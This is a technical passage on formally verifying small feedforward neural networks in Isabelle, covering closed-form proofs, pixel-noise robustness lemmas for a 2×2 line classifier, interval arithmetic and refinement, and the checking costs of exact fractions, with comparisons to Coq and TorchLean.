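A developer could also run the four arrows through TensorFlow, which is quick and requires no knowledge of logic. This test is more direct evidence of how the finished program classifies these images, because it runs the program itself, including its rounding, whereas the lemma is about an idealized network. The agreement lemmas connect the program to the idealized network only through a text file of predictions, and Isabelle cannot check whether TensorFlow produced the numbers in that file.

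Stell argues in her thesis that testing alone cannot provide the mathematical guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Ground proofs about a list of test inputs have the same limitation. A theorem that the network classifies 10,000 listed images correctly would not guarantee that it classifies any other image correctly. Any conclusion about its accuracy on new images would rest on the same statistical reasoning as an ordinary test, and on the same assumption that the listed images are representative.

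The proof establishes what the definition computes on those inputs, regardless of rounding or the order in which a program adds up the products. This is a modest gain for compass, whose outputs for the four arrows are far apart. It would matter more for an input with two nearly equal outputs, where different hardware or software could change TensorFlow's answer. Even then, the proof would only determine the class in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the class a particular machine reports.

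More importantly, the agreement lemmas check the definition that other proofs will use. A theorem about every image in some range is of little use if the import has mixed up the weights. A TensorFlow test cannot detect this error because it does not run the Isabelle version, but the lemmas can, at least on the inputs they cover. Isabelle also checks them again whenever someone rebuilds the theories, so a proof would fail if a later change to the importer affected the outputs for those inputs.

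A single ground result can also refute a general claim. For example, the damaged arrow above is a counterexample to the conjecture that compass assigns every image within Hamming distance 2 of the NW arrow to NW, so one evaluation proves the conjecture false in Isabelle. A TensorFlow test could suggest the same counterexample, but its result would not be a theorem that other proofs could use.

Results for individual inputs can establish a general claim only if they cover every case, such as all 512 images whose pixels are 0 or 1. It is hard to decide what to prove about these images. Only the four arrows have labels, so somebody would have to choose a class for each of the other 508 images, including the blank one, or state a property that needs no labels, such as a minimum gap between the two largest outputs. Such a proof would still not apply to an image with even one slightly gray pixel.

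## Properties proved for whole ranges of inputs

A camera may record a white pixel as 0.01, 0.0137 or any other number close to 0. Brucker and Stell note that a common definition of safety for neural networks requires that such small differences not change the predicted class.

A statement about all such changes needs a variable for each uncertain pixel. Generated code cannot evaluate terms with variables, and the other two evaluators stop at comparisons that depend on them. A proof therefore has to turn the network into a formula in its inputs and then use the assumed ranges to decide the comparisons. Brucker and Stell do this for their line classifier.

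### A closed form for the line classifier

The line classifier takes a 2×2-pixel grayscale image, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and classifies it as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has four inputs, a hidden layer of 16 neurons, and three outputs. The hidden neurons use the binary step function, which is 1 for positive totals and 0 otherwise.

The inputs are x₃, x₂, x₁ and x₀, in this order. If the network receives the image row by row, as compass does, the pixels are:

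```
x₃  x₂
x₁  x₀
```

The lemma `grid_closed` gives a formula for the outputs that holds for all real values of the four inputs. The outputs depend only on one number:

y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀)

Let s₅ be 1 if y is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other thresholds. After some rearranging, the formula is:

- Output 0 = 1 − s₅ + s₇ − s₉ + s₁₁ − s₁₉ + s₂₁ − s₂₃ + s₂₅
- Output 1 = s₅ − s₇ + s₂₃ − s₂₅
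- Output 2 = s₉ − s₁₁ + s₁₉ − s₂₁

As y increases, the steps change from 0 to 1 one after another. At y = 6, for example, only s₅ is 1, so the outputs are 0, 1 and 0. The thresholds divide the possible values of y into nine ranges:

| y | Outputs | Class | Black-and-white images in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | [1, 0, 0] | no line | y = 0, 2, 4 |
| above 5, up to 7 | [0, 1, 0] | horizontal | y = 6 |
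| above 7, up to 9 | [1, 0, 0] | no line | y = 8 |
| above 9, up to 11 | [0, 0, 1] | vertical | y = 10 |
| above 11, up to 19 | [1, 0, 0] | no line | y = 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| above 19, up to 21 | [0, 0, 1] | vertical | y = 20 |
| above 21, up to 23 | [1, 0, 0] | no line | y = 22 |
| above 23, up to 25 | [0, 1, 0] | horizontal | y = 24 |
| above 25 | [1, 0, 0] | no line | y = 26, 28, 30 |

The class names in the table follow from the formula and the pixel order. Brucker and Stell's diagram of the network lists "horizontal", "vertical" and "no line" from top to bottom, but output 0 must stand for "no line" because it equals 1 for a blank image.

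In a black-and-white image, the four pixels are the binary digits of a number from 0 to 15, and y is twice that number. Each of the 16 images therefore has a different even value of y, and none falls on a threshold because the thresholds are all odd. The top row, left column, right column and bottom row give 6, 10, 20 and 24, which are exactly the values the network classifies as lines. The network therefore classifies all 16 images correctly, which agrees with the 100% accuracy that Brucker and Stell report for black lines.

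`auto` proves the closed form by unfolding the definitions of the network, the prediction function and the two activation functions, and then distinguishing lists of four inputs from all other lists, for which the result is `None`.

### How the network got its weights

The University of Exeter's *Theory Grid_Layers* says the weights came from training with TensorFlow's Python interface but omits the training details for lack of space. Unusually, the weights in y are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and every other number in the formula is also whole, unlike the weights of compass.

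The step function makes this even more surprising. TensorFlow's usual training methods adjust each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. A tiny change in the total of a step neuron almost never changes its output, so these methods provide no information about how to adjust the weights that feed into it. Brucker and Stell do not explain how the weights were obtained. Somebody may have chosen the hidden weights by hand and trained only the output layer, or trained the network with a smoother function and later replaced that with the step function.

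The hidden layer also has more neurons than necessary, since the formula contains only eight steps and eight would have been enough. None of this affects the theorems, which are about the network as imported. But it makes the example weak evidence about how easy it is to find such a formula for a network with ordinary trained weights.

The introduction to the example also mistakenly assigns both the identity and the binary step to the hidden layer. The formula shows that the hidden layer uses the binary step and the output layer uses the identity. The name of the model's folder, which ends in `binary-step_linear`, is consistent with this.

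### The output is never ambiguous

The theorem `grid_image` states that any result the network returns is one of the lists [0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0]. Brucker and Stell conclude that the classification is never ambiguous, meaning that two outputs are never 1 at the same time. A companion theorem, `grid_image_approx`, states the same fact about the set of all possible results.

The formula contains eight comparisons, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of results. Only nine can occur, because a number greater than 7, for example, is also greater than 5. These are the rows of the table above. Isabelle derives the theorem from the closed form by working through the cases and discarding the contradictory ones.

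The result holds for all real inputs, even for a pixel of −7 or 300.

From the same theorem, Brucker and Stell prove that the largest output always exceeds the second largest by at least 1. The step function makes this gap exactly 1 everywhere, so the gap does not indicate how far an image is from the border between two classes. For example, the network returns [0, 1, 0] at y = 7 and [1, 0, 0] at y = 7.000001. In a network with smoother activation functions, a large gap could indicate that an image is far from the border.

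### How much noise each line tolerates

Suppose every pixel of a line image can differ from its intended value by up to ε but stays between 0 and 1. Black pixels can then only get lighter, and white pixels only darker.

For a line in the top row, x₃ and x₂ are black and y = 6. Lighter black pixels lower y by at most 2(ε + 2ε) = 6ε, and darker white pixels raise it by at most 2(4ε + 8ε) = 24ε. The image keeps its class as long as y is above 5 and no higher than 7, which requires

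6ε < 1 and 24ε ≤ 1

The second condition is stricter, so the largest tolerable noise is 1/24, or about 0.0417. The other lines work the same way:

| Line | y | Largest fall | Largest rise | Tolerated noise | Noise in Brucker and Stell's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 6 | 6ε | 24ε | ε ≤ 1/24 | 0.04 |
| Bottom row | 24 | 24ε | 6ε | ε < 1/24 | 0.04 |
| Left column | 10 | 10ε | 20ε | ε ≤ 1/20 | 0.05 |
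| Right column | 20 | 20ε | 10ε | ε < 1/20 | 0.04 for black pixels, 0.1 for white ones |

Brucker and Stell's four lemmas are therefore close to the best possible. The lemma for the left column cannot be improved with equal noise on every pixel, since 1/20 is exactly 0.05. With both white pixels at 0.05, y is exactly 11, and the network still returns "vertical" because the step function returns 0 for a total of 0. The lemma leaves no margin for rounding error, so a program that calculated y as slightly above 11 would return "no line".

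The right column shows the effect of the same convention on the other side. If both black pixels faded to 0.95, y would be exactly 19, which belongs to "no line". A lemma that allowed a fade of 0.05 would be false, so Brucker and Stell use 0.96 as the lower limit for the black pixels. They allow the white pixels to reach 0.1, which is the maximum because it raises y to exactly 21.

Different limits for black and white pixels would also strengthen the lemma for the top row. Its white pixels can't go beyond 1/24, but its black pixels could fade by 0.16 without changing the class.

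The lemmas with 0.04 also depend on restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1. If noise could push a black pixel above 1 or a white one below 0, y could change by up to 30ε in either direction, and the tolerance for all four lines would fall to about 1/30, which is less than 0.04.

Evaluating only the two extreme images, those with the lowest and highest y, and comparing their classes does not prove a noise lemma. The network finds no line at y = 4 or y = 8, but it finds a horizontal line at y = 6. The extremes are sufficient if both values of y lie in the same row of the table, but one needs the closed form to know this.

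### Images without a line

All four lemmas start from an image of a line, so none covers noise on the other 12 images. Two of these tolerate less noise than any of the lines. If only x₂ is black, y is 4, and equal noise on the three white pixels raises it by up to 26ε. Since the threshold is 5, the image tolerates noise of only 1/26, or about 0.038. The same limit applies to the image with only x₂ white, for which y is 26.

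With noise of 0.04, the first of these images can become:

```
0.04  1
0.04  0.04
```

Now y is 5.04, and the network reports a horizontal line in what is plainly a single black dot.

Brucker and Stell's theory also defines a function `range_of`, which gives the range from 0 to 0.04 for a white pixel and from 0.96 to 1 for any other. The four lemmas do not use this function. A single theorem that used it to cover noise on all 16 images would be false with these ranges, because of the two fragile images.

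### The published misclassification

*Theory Grid_Layers* illustrates adversarial examples with an image that a human expert would very likely classify as "no line". According to the description, the network classifies the image as a horizontal line, although the upper right pixel has a value of only 0.05.

The imported network cannot produce this result if the other three pixels are black or white. A pixel of 0.05 contributes at most 16 · 0.05 = 0.8 to y, and the y value of every black-and-white image is at least 1 away from the nearest threshold, so replacing the light gray pixel with a white one would not change the class. The network would therefore have to classify the resulting black-and-white image as a horizontal line too, and it does this only when the image contains one.

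If the network receives the pixels row by row, the upper right pixel is x₂, which has even less influence. At 0.05, it adds only 0.2. The illustration may therefore come from a different version of the network, though the sources do not mention one.

A slightly darker pixel would give a real example. If x₂ is black, x₀ is 0.07 and the other two pixels are white, then y is 5.12 and the network classifies the image as a horizontal line. The general warning about small changes is therefore correct for this network, even though the published image does not demonstrate it. The closed form can be used to check this because it gives the exact distance of every image from every threshold.

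### The proofs with lists and with matrices

With lists, the proof of each noise lemma is the single call `simp add: Let_def`. The closed form is one of the simplifier's standard rules in this theory, so the simplifier replaces the network with the formula. `Let_def` then substitutes the full expression for y into each of the eight comparisons. For the top row with noise of 0.04, the assumptions imply that y is between 5.76 and 6.96, so the simplifier can prove that y − 5 is positive and that the other seven differences are not, which leaves the list [0, 1, 0].

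With matrices, the same call leaves a goal about two vectors. `normalization` then evaluates the vector operations as far as the variables allow, and `argo` proves the remaining inequalities.

The matrix lemmas depend on an oracle because their proofs use `normalization`. The list scripts do not call an evaluator, but the simplifier might still use a fact that Isabelle proved by running generated code during the import. The command `thm_oracles` would show whether a named theorem such as `grid_closed` depends on an oracle in this way.

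`simp` alone proves the noise lemmas for the version that calculates with matrices but accepts and returns lists. The lemmas still depend on the oracle, because the proof of this version's closed form uses `normalization`.

The noise lemmas have no names in any version, so later proofs cannot refer to them. A user who wants to build on one has to restate it with a name.

### Calculating with intervals

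In her thesis, Stell calls the approach used for the line classifier "closed-form verification" and describes it as symbolic execution that produces an exact definition. The formula becomes harder to handle as the network grows, partly because each additional step or ReLU can double the number of cases. She proposes interval analysis as a more scalable alternative.

Its calculations follow rules such as these:

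- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- k · [a, b] = [ka, kb] for a positive number k

If an activation function never decreases, it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval. For the top row with noise of 0.04, the calculation is:

2([0.96, 1] + 2[0.96, 1] + 4[0, 0.04] + 8[0, 0.04]) = [5.76, 6.96]

Subtracting 5 gives [0.76, 1.96], so s₅ is the interval [1, 1]. All the other steps give [0, 0], and the outputs are exactly 0, 1 and 0. This proves the noise lemma without using a variable. The interval endpoints are ordinary numbers, so even generated code could perform the calculation.

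The step from this calculation to a statement about all images in the range needs a theorem. Brucker and Stell (2026), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, prove it for functions of one real variable. Let f be such a function and F a function on intervals. They use two conditions:

- F is an interval extension of f if F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)] for every x.
- F is inclusion isotonic if F(X) is contained in F(Y) whenever X is contained in Y.

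If F meets both conditions, then F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X. Brucker and Stell call this the fundamental theorem of interval analysis. It holds because, for any x in X, the interval [x, x] is contained in X, so F([x, x]) is contained in F(X). F([x, x]) equals [f(x), f(x)], so f(x) is in F(X).

An F that applies f only to the two ends of an interval can fail the second condition. For f(x) = x(1 − x), this F maps [0, 1] to [0, 0], because f is 0 at both ends, yet f(1/2) is 1/4. F is therefore an interval extension of f but is not inclusion isotonic. Brucker and Stell prove that using only the ends is safe for functions of the form ax + b.

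They also prove that addition, subtraction, negation and multiplication are inclusion isotonic, and so is division when neither interval contains 0. Composing such functions preserves the property. Further lemmas cover list operations, including applying a function to each element, combining two lists element by element, and summing the results. The list encoding builds a dense layer from these operations.

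According to Stell, the thesis proves that neural network computations are inclusion isotonic interval extensions. Her publication list also includes an AFP entry, *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks*, which she had not yet submitted in July 2025.

Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell present the interval theory in *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* as a tool for checking programs in general, not just networks. It can be used, for example, to show that a calculation stays within the range of numbers that the hardware can represent.

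### Overestimation

Interval bounds are always safe, but they can be too wide. Suppose that x₂ is black, x₃ and x₀ are white, and x₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Then y = 4 + 8x₁, which gives the interval [4, 8]. The thresholds 5 and 7 are both inside it, so s₅ and s₇ are each [0, 1]. The remaining steps are 0, and the calculation for output 1 is

s₅ − s₇ = [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]

But output 1 can never be −1, because y would have to be above 7 without being above 5. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the two steps as independent, although both depend on the same y. *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*, a 2017 paper about a verification toolbox, identifies this neglect of dependencies as a reason results can be overly conservative.

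The problem gets worse if y can have any value. Each of the eight steps then has the interval [0, 1], and the bounds are [−3, 5] for output 0 and [−2, 2] for each of the other two. Interval analysis in this form therefore could not prove that the output is never ambiguous, even though this follows easily from the closed form.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds if each variable occurs only once in a calculation, which is why the interval for y in the noise lemma was exact. In networks with several layers, however, an input usually reaches an output through many neurons, so the bounds tend to get wider from layer to layer.

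### Splitting the intervals

The third method in Stell's thesis, interval refinement, splits the input range into smaller pieces, calculates bounds for each piece and combines them. In the last example, two pieces are enough:

- For x₁ in [0, 0.25], y is in [4, 6]. Then s₅ is [0, 1] and s₇ is [0, 0], so output 1 is in [0, 1].
- For x₁ in [0.25, 0.5], y is in [6, 8]. Then s₅ is [1, 1] and s₇ is [0, 1], so output 1 is again in [0, 1].

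Together the pieces give [0, 1], and the impossible value −1 has disappeared, since neither piece contains both thresholds.

In general, the bounds improve with the number of pieces. Brucker and Stell measure the remaining error by the excess width, which is the width of the calculated interval minus the width of the true range of f. They split an interval X into N equal pieces and prove

excess width ≤ 2 · C · width(X) / N

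The theorem requires F to be an inclusion isotonic interval extension of f. It also has two conditions about how quickly values can change. The first is that f is Lipschitz continuous on X, meaning that there is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for all x and x′ in X. The second concerns F and the number C. For every piece P, the width of F(P) must be at most C times the width of P.

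For example, the function x(1 − x) has range [0, 0.25] on [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic without splitting gives [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1], because it treats x and 1 − x as independent. For this function, F(P) is exactly as wide as P, so C is 1 and the theorem's limit is 2/N.

| Pieces N | Calculated range | Excess width | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 1 |
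| 4 | [0, 0.375] | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 10 | [0, 0.3] | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 100 | [0, 0.255] | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The error in the last four rows is a quarter of the theorem's limit, and both shrink in proportion to 1/N. Activation functions can contain products of this kind. For example, Swish multiplies v by a function of v.

The bound goes to 0 only if the same C works for every N. A related lemma in the theory omits C and establishes only that, for a given N, the bound holds with some number L. If X has positive width, a large enough L makes this true of any error, so a proof of convergence needs the version with an explicit C.

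These refinement theorems cover only functions of one real variable, so they don't apply to networks with several inputs. Refining a range for the line classifier would mean splitting the range of each of its four pixels, and ten pieces per pixel would give 10,000 combinations.

The theorem would not apply to the line classifier in any case, because a step function is not Lipschitz continuous. An arbitrarily small change in input across the threshold can move the output from 0 to 1, so no L is large enough. Splitting still helped in the example because the pieces separated the two thresholds. The fundamental theorem does not require Lipschitz continuity, and the interval bounds for the line classifier are valid with or without splitting.

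### Noise bounds from a Lipschitz constant

For networks with continuous activation functions, a Lipschitz constant can also limit the effect of noise directly. In the NOR neuron, the hard sigmoid changes by at most 0.2 when its total changes by 1. If each input changes by at most ε, the output therefore changes by at most

0.2 · (4.7319 + 4.6107) · ε ≈ 1.87ε

For the input (0, 1), the output is 0.0326. If outputs below 1/2 count as 0, this output can rise by 0.4674 before the answer changes, so noise below 0.25 is safe.

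This bound is cautious because it allows both inputs to fall at once, which would take the first below 0. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the first lies in [0, ε] and the second in [1 − ε, 1]. Interval arithmetic then gives a highest possible total of −2.3370 + 4.6107ε, which is negative for ε up to about 0.506. The neuron therefore tolerates about twice as much noise as the bound from the Lipschitz constant guarantees.

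The constant 1.87, however, applies to every input, whereas the interval calculation is valid only for a range around (0, 1). Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. Brucker and Stell prove the corresponding rule for interval widths: if one function multiplies widths by at most C and the next by at most D, the two together multiply them by at most D · C. The product can be far too large, because the worst case in one layer does not always lead to the worst case in the next.

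## Checking times and the network sizes they allow

The time Isabelle takes to check a prediction depends on the network's size, activation functions and encoding, and on the evaluator. Compass needs a few dozen multiplications to classify an image, while a network that classifies handwritten digits can need a hundred thousand, and the numbers get longer in its later layers.

### Published evidence about speed

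According to Brucker and Stell's manual, `eval` is much faster than the alternatives in many scenarios, but the manual gives no numbers for this comparison. The abstracts of their 2023 paper and Stell's thesis contain no checking times either. Readers who want measurements in seconds have to look in the full texts or run the theories from the Zenodo dataset.

The closest available comparison is one that Aehlig and colleagues made with Isabelle 2011. Their speed ratios for the three evaluators, multiplied together, imply that generated code is at least 450 times as fast as rewriting. However, the test programs were not neural networks, and the ratios could differ for calculations with long fractions.

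Brucker and Stell switch from the default evaluator to `eval` for every import of compass and the line classifier. Compass does not strictly need `eval`, since `normalization` proves the size check for the handwritten compass networks, which have the same layer sizes as the imported one. For the list version, they use `normalization` to compare four predictions with TensorFlow's and `eval` to compare the whole file. Speed may have mattered even with 46 weights and biases, but habit would explain the choice equally well.

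Whole AFP entries have at least a rough time limit. Isabelle builds theories in units called sessions, and the archive keeps the slowest ones in a separate group. In *Non-slow AFP sessions*, Makarius (2017) put the practical limit for the other sessions at about one hour of processor time. Two sessions on differential equations had just moved out of the slow group, although they still took 66 and 67 minutes on an old test machine.

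Even with an exact build time for Neural_Networks, we could infer little about how long one prediction takes, because most of the entry's 24 theories prove general facts. In the printed document, Lipschitz continuity takes up 56 of the 210 pages, and all the examples together take up 19.

### Multiplications per prediction

With lists or matrices, a prediction takes one multiplication per weight, while the graph encoding repeats work for every path through the network.

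The table compares the two library examples with an illustrative network for handwritten digits. This network takes images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and ten outputs.

| Network | Layer sizes | Weights and biases | Multiplications with lists or matrices | Arc values with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | 9, 3, 4 | 46 | 39 | 124 |
| Line classifier | 4, 16, 3 | 131 | 112 | 243 |
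| Handwritten digits | 784, 128, 10 | 101,770 | 101,632 | 1,004,810 |

One prediction by the digit network takes about 2,600 times as many multiplications as one by compass, and about five times as many as running compass on all 512 black-and-white images (512 × 39 = 19,968).

Extra layers add little work to the list version of a network but make the graph version impractical. A second hidden layer of 128 neurons would add 16,384 multiplications to the list version of the digit network, for a total of 118,016. The graph version would calculate about 129 million arc values, and even a faster evaluator would become too slow as more layers were added.

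A closed form can avoid most of this work. Once Isabelle has proved the formula for the line classifier, each prediction takes four multiplications instead of 112, plus 16 comparisons. If a network uses only the identity activation, its layers merge into a single weighted sum per output. The digit network would then need 784 × 10 = 7,840 multiplications, but it could do no more than a network without a hidden layer. Layers with ReLU do not merge this way.

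### One-time and recurring costs

Isabelle imports a network once per build, but it has to do new work for every lemma about a prediction.

During the import, the ML program decodes four bytes for each weight or bias, for a total of 184 bytes for compass and 407,080 for the digit network. This is little work for an ordinary program. The definition in the logic is much larger because each weight becomes a fraction, whose numerator and denominator Isabelle writes as terms with one symbol per binary digit. At about 50 binary digits per weight, the definition of the digit network would contain about five million of these symbols, and the kernel has to type-check the whole term.

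With lists or matrices, the import defines one constant for each layer and a few for the whole network. The graph encoding defines a constant for every neuron and every arc. This gives 20 neurons and 43 arcs for compass. It would give 932 neurons and 101,642 arcs for the digit network, so the kernel would have to process more than 100,000 definitions before anyone could state a theorem.

The next step after the definition is to prove that the network is well-formed. With lists, Isabelle mainly counts the weights and biases of each neuron and looks up the activation functions. It does not multiply any weights, so the time this proof takes depends on the number of weights but not on the length of their fractions.

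A general theorem covers the conditions on arcs and identifiers in the University of Exeter's graph theory, so Isabelle does not have to prove them again for each network. But Isabelle still has to build the graph when it calculates a prediction, and the function that adds an arc must check it against the arcs already present. If the function compares each new arc with all of them, building the graph takes 903 comparisons for the compass network and about 5.2 billion for the digit network.

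Each call to `eval` collects the code equations again, then prints and compiles a new program that includes all the weights. For the digit network, compiling a program with 101,770 fractions could easily take longer than the multiplications.

It therefore helps to put many inputs into one lemma. Brucker and Stell's comparison with a whole file of predictions compiles the network once and runs it on every row, whereas their four lemmas about the compass arrows compile it four times. The extra compilations make no practical difference for 46 numbers, but somebody with 10,000 test images should avoid writing a separate lemma for each one.

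### Fractions that grow with each layer

Floating-point numbers have a fixed length, and a program rounds the result of each operation to fit. Isabelle's exact fractions have no such limit. The nine-place weights of compass can add up to nine decimal places in each dense layer. For the northwest arrow, the first hidden neuron outputs exactly

0.826468387

After the second layer, the network's first output for the same arrow is exactly

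1.096693766482075955

TensorFlow would keep only about the first seven digits. With eight-place weights, each layer would add up to eight places instead of nine.

The intermediate results are longer still. Isabelle adds two fractions by multiplying their denominators and then dividing out common factors. In the second layer of compass, denominators can be as large as 10¹⁸, so their product can be as large as 10³⁶, which has 120 binary digits. A processor handles only 64 bits at once, so the ML program has to spread the number over several machine words.

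This affects generated code fairly little, because ordinary ML systems have efficient procedures for long integers. It affects rewriting much more. A nine-place weight has a numerator of up to 30 binary digits, and long multiplication of two such numbers involves up to 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of digits. In the third layer, one factor can have 60 binary digits, which doubles the number of pairs. The kernel has to justify every step of the multiplication and of the search for common factors after each addition.

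Black-and-white inputs make the first layer much faster to evaluate because every weight is multiplied by 0 or 1. In the digit network, this covers 100,352 of the 101,632 multiplications. Both factors can be long in the other 1,280. Grayscale inputs don't have this advantage, and the way they are saved can make the fractions longer. The manual recommends writing test data with NumPy's `savetxt`, which by default prints 18 digits after the decimal point in scientific notation. A pixel of 0.1 stored as a 32-bit number then becomes 0.1000000014901161194, with 19 decimal places. With nine-place weights, totals can have 28 decimal places in the first layer and 37 in the second. Users can avoid this by writing the inputs with fewer digits, as long as they give TensorFlow the same rounded values.

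The change to Poly/ML that Brucker traced in November 2025 shortened the first bias of the compass network from 12 decimal places to nine. In a message signed Achim and Amy (2025), he and Stell considered the new value acceptable because 32-bit floating-point numbers are precise to only about seven or eight decimal digits.

Checking with exact weights need not be slower than checking with shortened ones. The stored value of this bias has 31 decimal places, but as the fraction 15208645/2³¹ it has a numerator of 24 binary digits and a denominator of 32. The shortened value, 7082077/10⁹, needs almost as many, 23 and 30. Keeping the binary fractions would therefore add little checking time, although very small weights would have larger denominators.

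For networks that use only ReLU or the identity, a user could avoid fractions almost entirely. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10⁹ turns them into whole numbers and makes every total 10⁹ times as large. ReLU preserves this factor, since max(0, cv) = c · max(0, v) for positive c. The user would then multiply the second layer's weights by 10⁹ and its biases by 10¹⁸, which makes every output 10¹⁸ times as large and leaves the class unchanged. The program would still multiply long integers, but it would not have to look for common factors after each addition. A proof that this version gives the same class would make it a legitimate code equation, so the reader would not have to trust anything more.

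### Activation functions and the length of fractions

Some activation functions stop the growth in digits. The binary step returns 0 or 1 however many digits its input has, and the hard sigmoid does the same for inputs outside its middle range. The line classifier also has whole-number weights, so it never needs fractions for black-and-white images.

Taylor polynomials have the opposite effect. If v has d decimal places, vⁿ can have nd, so a polynomial of degree n multiplies the number of places by about n. The next dense layer adds another nine. Brucker and Stell's Taylor version of ELU, for example, uses such a polynomial for negative totals.

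| Dense layer | Places with ReLU | Places with Taylor ELU, degree 2 | Places with Taylor ELU, degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | 99 |
| 3 | 27 | 63 | 999 |
| 4 | 36 | 135 | 9,999 |

The table gives the maximum number of decimal places in a layer's totals, for whole-number inputs and nine-place weights. It leaves out the digits added by dividing by factorials. This number grows by a constant amount per layer with ReLU, but by a roughly constant factor with a Taylor polynomial, so a more accurate polynomial takes longer to evaluate. Degree 2 keeps the fractions short but approximates the exponential poorly, as the NOR neuron's wrong answer for (0, 0) showed.

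Functions that divide create a further problem. In that example, the total is 2.2737 and the degree-2 sigmoid returns exactly

200000000/462231169

The denominator is no longer a power of ten, and another neuron would almost certainly have a different one. Adding up the outputs in the next layer requires a common denominator, which can have as many digits as all the separate denominators put together.

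Suppose that the hidden layer of the digit network has nine-place totals of moderate size. The common denominator for its 128 neurons could then reach these lengths:

| Hidden activation | Decimal digits per denominator | Decimal digits in the common denominator |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Softsign | about 10 | about 1,300 |
| Taylor sigmoid, degree 2 | about 20 | about 2,500 |
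| Taylor sigmoid, degree 10 | about 98 | about 12,500 |

The number of multiplications is the same in all four rows, so this count alone is a poor guide to the checking time. The problem also occurs with softsign, not just with Taylor versions. Every evaluator can calculate softsign exactly using only an absolute value, an addition and a division, but in a wide layer the exact result becomes very long.

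Interval arithmetic can avoid this problem because the ends of an interval do not have to be exact. A calculation can round the lower end down and the upper end up after each step, which keeps the numbers short and the bounds valid. The `approximation` method works this way, and the inequalities it proves determine the class unless two outputs are nearly equal.

### Case splits in symbolic proofs

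A closed form for all inputs has to allow for both possible outputs of each step neuron. The line classifier has 16 step neurons, so its hidden layer can have up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of zeros and ones. Working through each pattern separately would be slow even for such a small network.

The actual proof needs only the nine intervals of y, because every hidden neuron depends on this one number.

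With ordinary trained weights, each hidden neuron would depend on a different combination of the pixels. The inputs for which a neuron's total is 0 form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in a space with any number of dimensions. A standard result in geometry limits the number of regions into which m hyperplanes can divide an n-dimensional space. For 16 neurons and four inputs, the limit is

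1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1820 = 2,517

A line classifier with less regular weights could thus have hundreds of times as many cases as the one in the library, but still far fewer than 65,536, because it has few inputs. The digit network has more inputs than hidden neurons, so every pattern of active and inactive neurons can occur if the weights are in general position. With 128 ReLU neurons, this gives 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

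The formula can also become unwieldy. If Isabelle substitutes the hidden neurons' expressions into the outputs, each of the digit network's ten outputs contains 128 × 784 products, more than a million in all. The list proofs for the line classifier use `Let_def`, which performs this kind of substitution, but it does no harm there because y is a short expression.

Noise lemmas need fewer cases because they cover only a small range around one image. Within this range, many totals keep the same sign, and only neurons whose totals can change sign require a case distinction. Ten such neurons give at most 1,024 cases, but 30 can give more than a billion. The published noise lemmas for the line classifier have no undecided steps, so `simp` settles each comparison directly. Their short proofs are therefore weak evidence that proofs would also be short for a network in which noise leaves dozens of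 neurons undecided.

Interval analysis handles these cases together, multiplying each known weight by both ends of an interval. A noise bound for the digit network therefore takes about 203,000 multiplications, however many neurons are undecided. This supports Stell's description of interval analysis as a "scalable approximation", but the bounds may be too wide to prove anything. Refining them by splitting brings back the exponential growth if every input has to be split. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶, so a practical method would have to choose a few pixels to split.

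### Sizes within reach

Compass and the line classifier are far too small for multiplication to be a problem for `eval`. For a network the size of the digit example, with ReLU and black-and-white inputs, the arithmetic alone should not stop generated code either. The size of the definition and the repeated compilation are more likely to be obstacles. The arithmetic would be a problem for rewriting, because the kernel would have to process over 100,000 additions of fractions for a single image. Rewriting is still useful for rechecking predictions of networks as small as compass.

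Proofs about all inputs reach their limit much earlier, and the number of weights does not predict where, because a narrow ReLU network can have millions of cases while a large network with only identity activations has one. The line classifier's 131 weights and biases are therefore not a general limit for closed forms. The number of comparisons that remain undecided in the range a theorem covers would be more informative.

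### Coq, TorchLean and Vehicle

The same growth occurs in other proof assistants. A 2023 development in Coq, since renamed Rocq, covers feedforward networks with piecewise affine activation functions. Such a function divides its inputs into regions, each with its own formula consisting of a weighted sum plus a constant. ReLU, for example, has two regions. The development converts the whole network into a single piecewise affine function and includes a proof that the conversion is correct.

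This proof covers every network of the supported kind, whereas Brucker and Stell have Isabelle derive a new closed form for each network. The user has to trust Coq's kernel and the definitions, but not a separate program that produces the formula. The number of regions remains a problem because combining 16 ReLU neurons into one layer can give 2¹⁶ regions, and composing two functions can require a region for every pair of regions from the two. For a wide network, the result may be too large to store, which would make even a correct conversion of little practical use.

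*TorchLean* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean 4, separates three tasks that Isabelle's `eval` proofs combine. A specification layer defines what a network means, a runtime layer executes it, and a verification layer handles bounds and other evidence about its outputs. All three share one representation of the network, which guards against changes in its meaning. In the usual workflow, a model passes from PyTorch through an exchange format to a separate verifier, and each conversion can change what it means.

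The definitions in *TorchLean* do not fix the type of number. Proofs can use real numbers, execution can use fractions or 32-bit floating-point numbers, and bounds can use intervals. Floating-point numbers keep the same length however many layers the network has, which avoids the growth described above. However, transferring a result from real numbers to the executed network then requires accounting for rounding.

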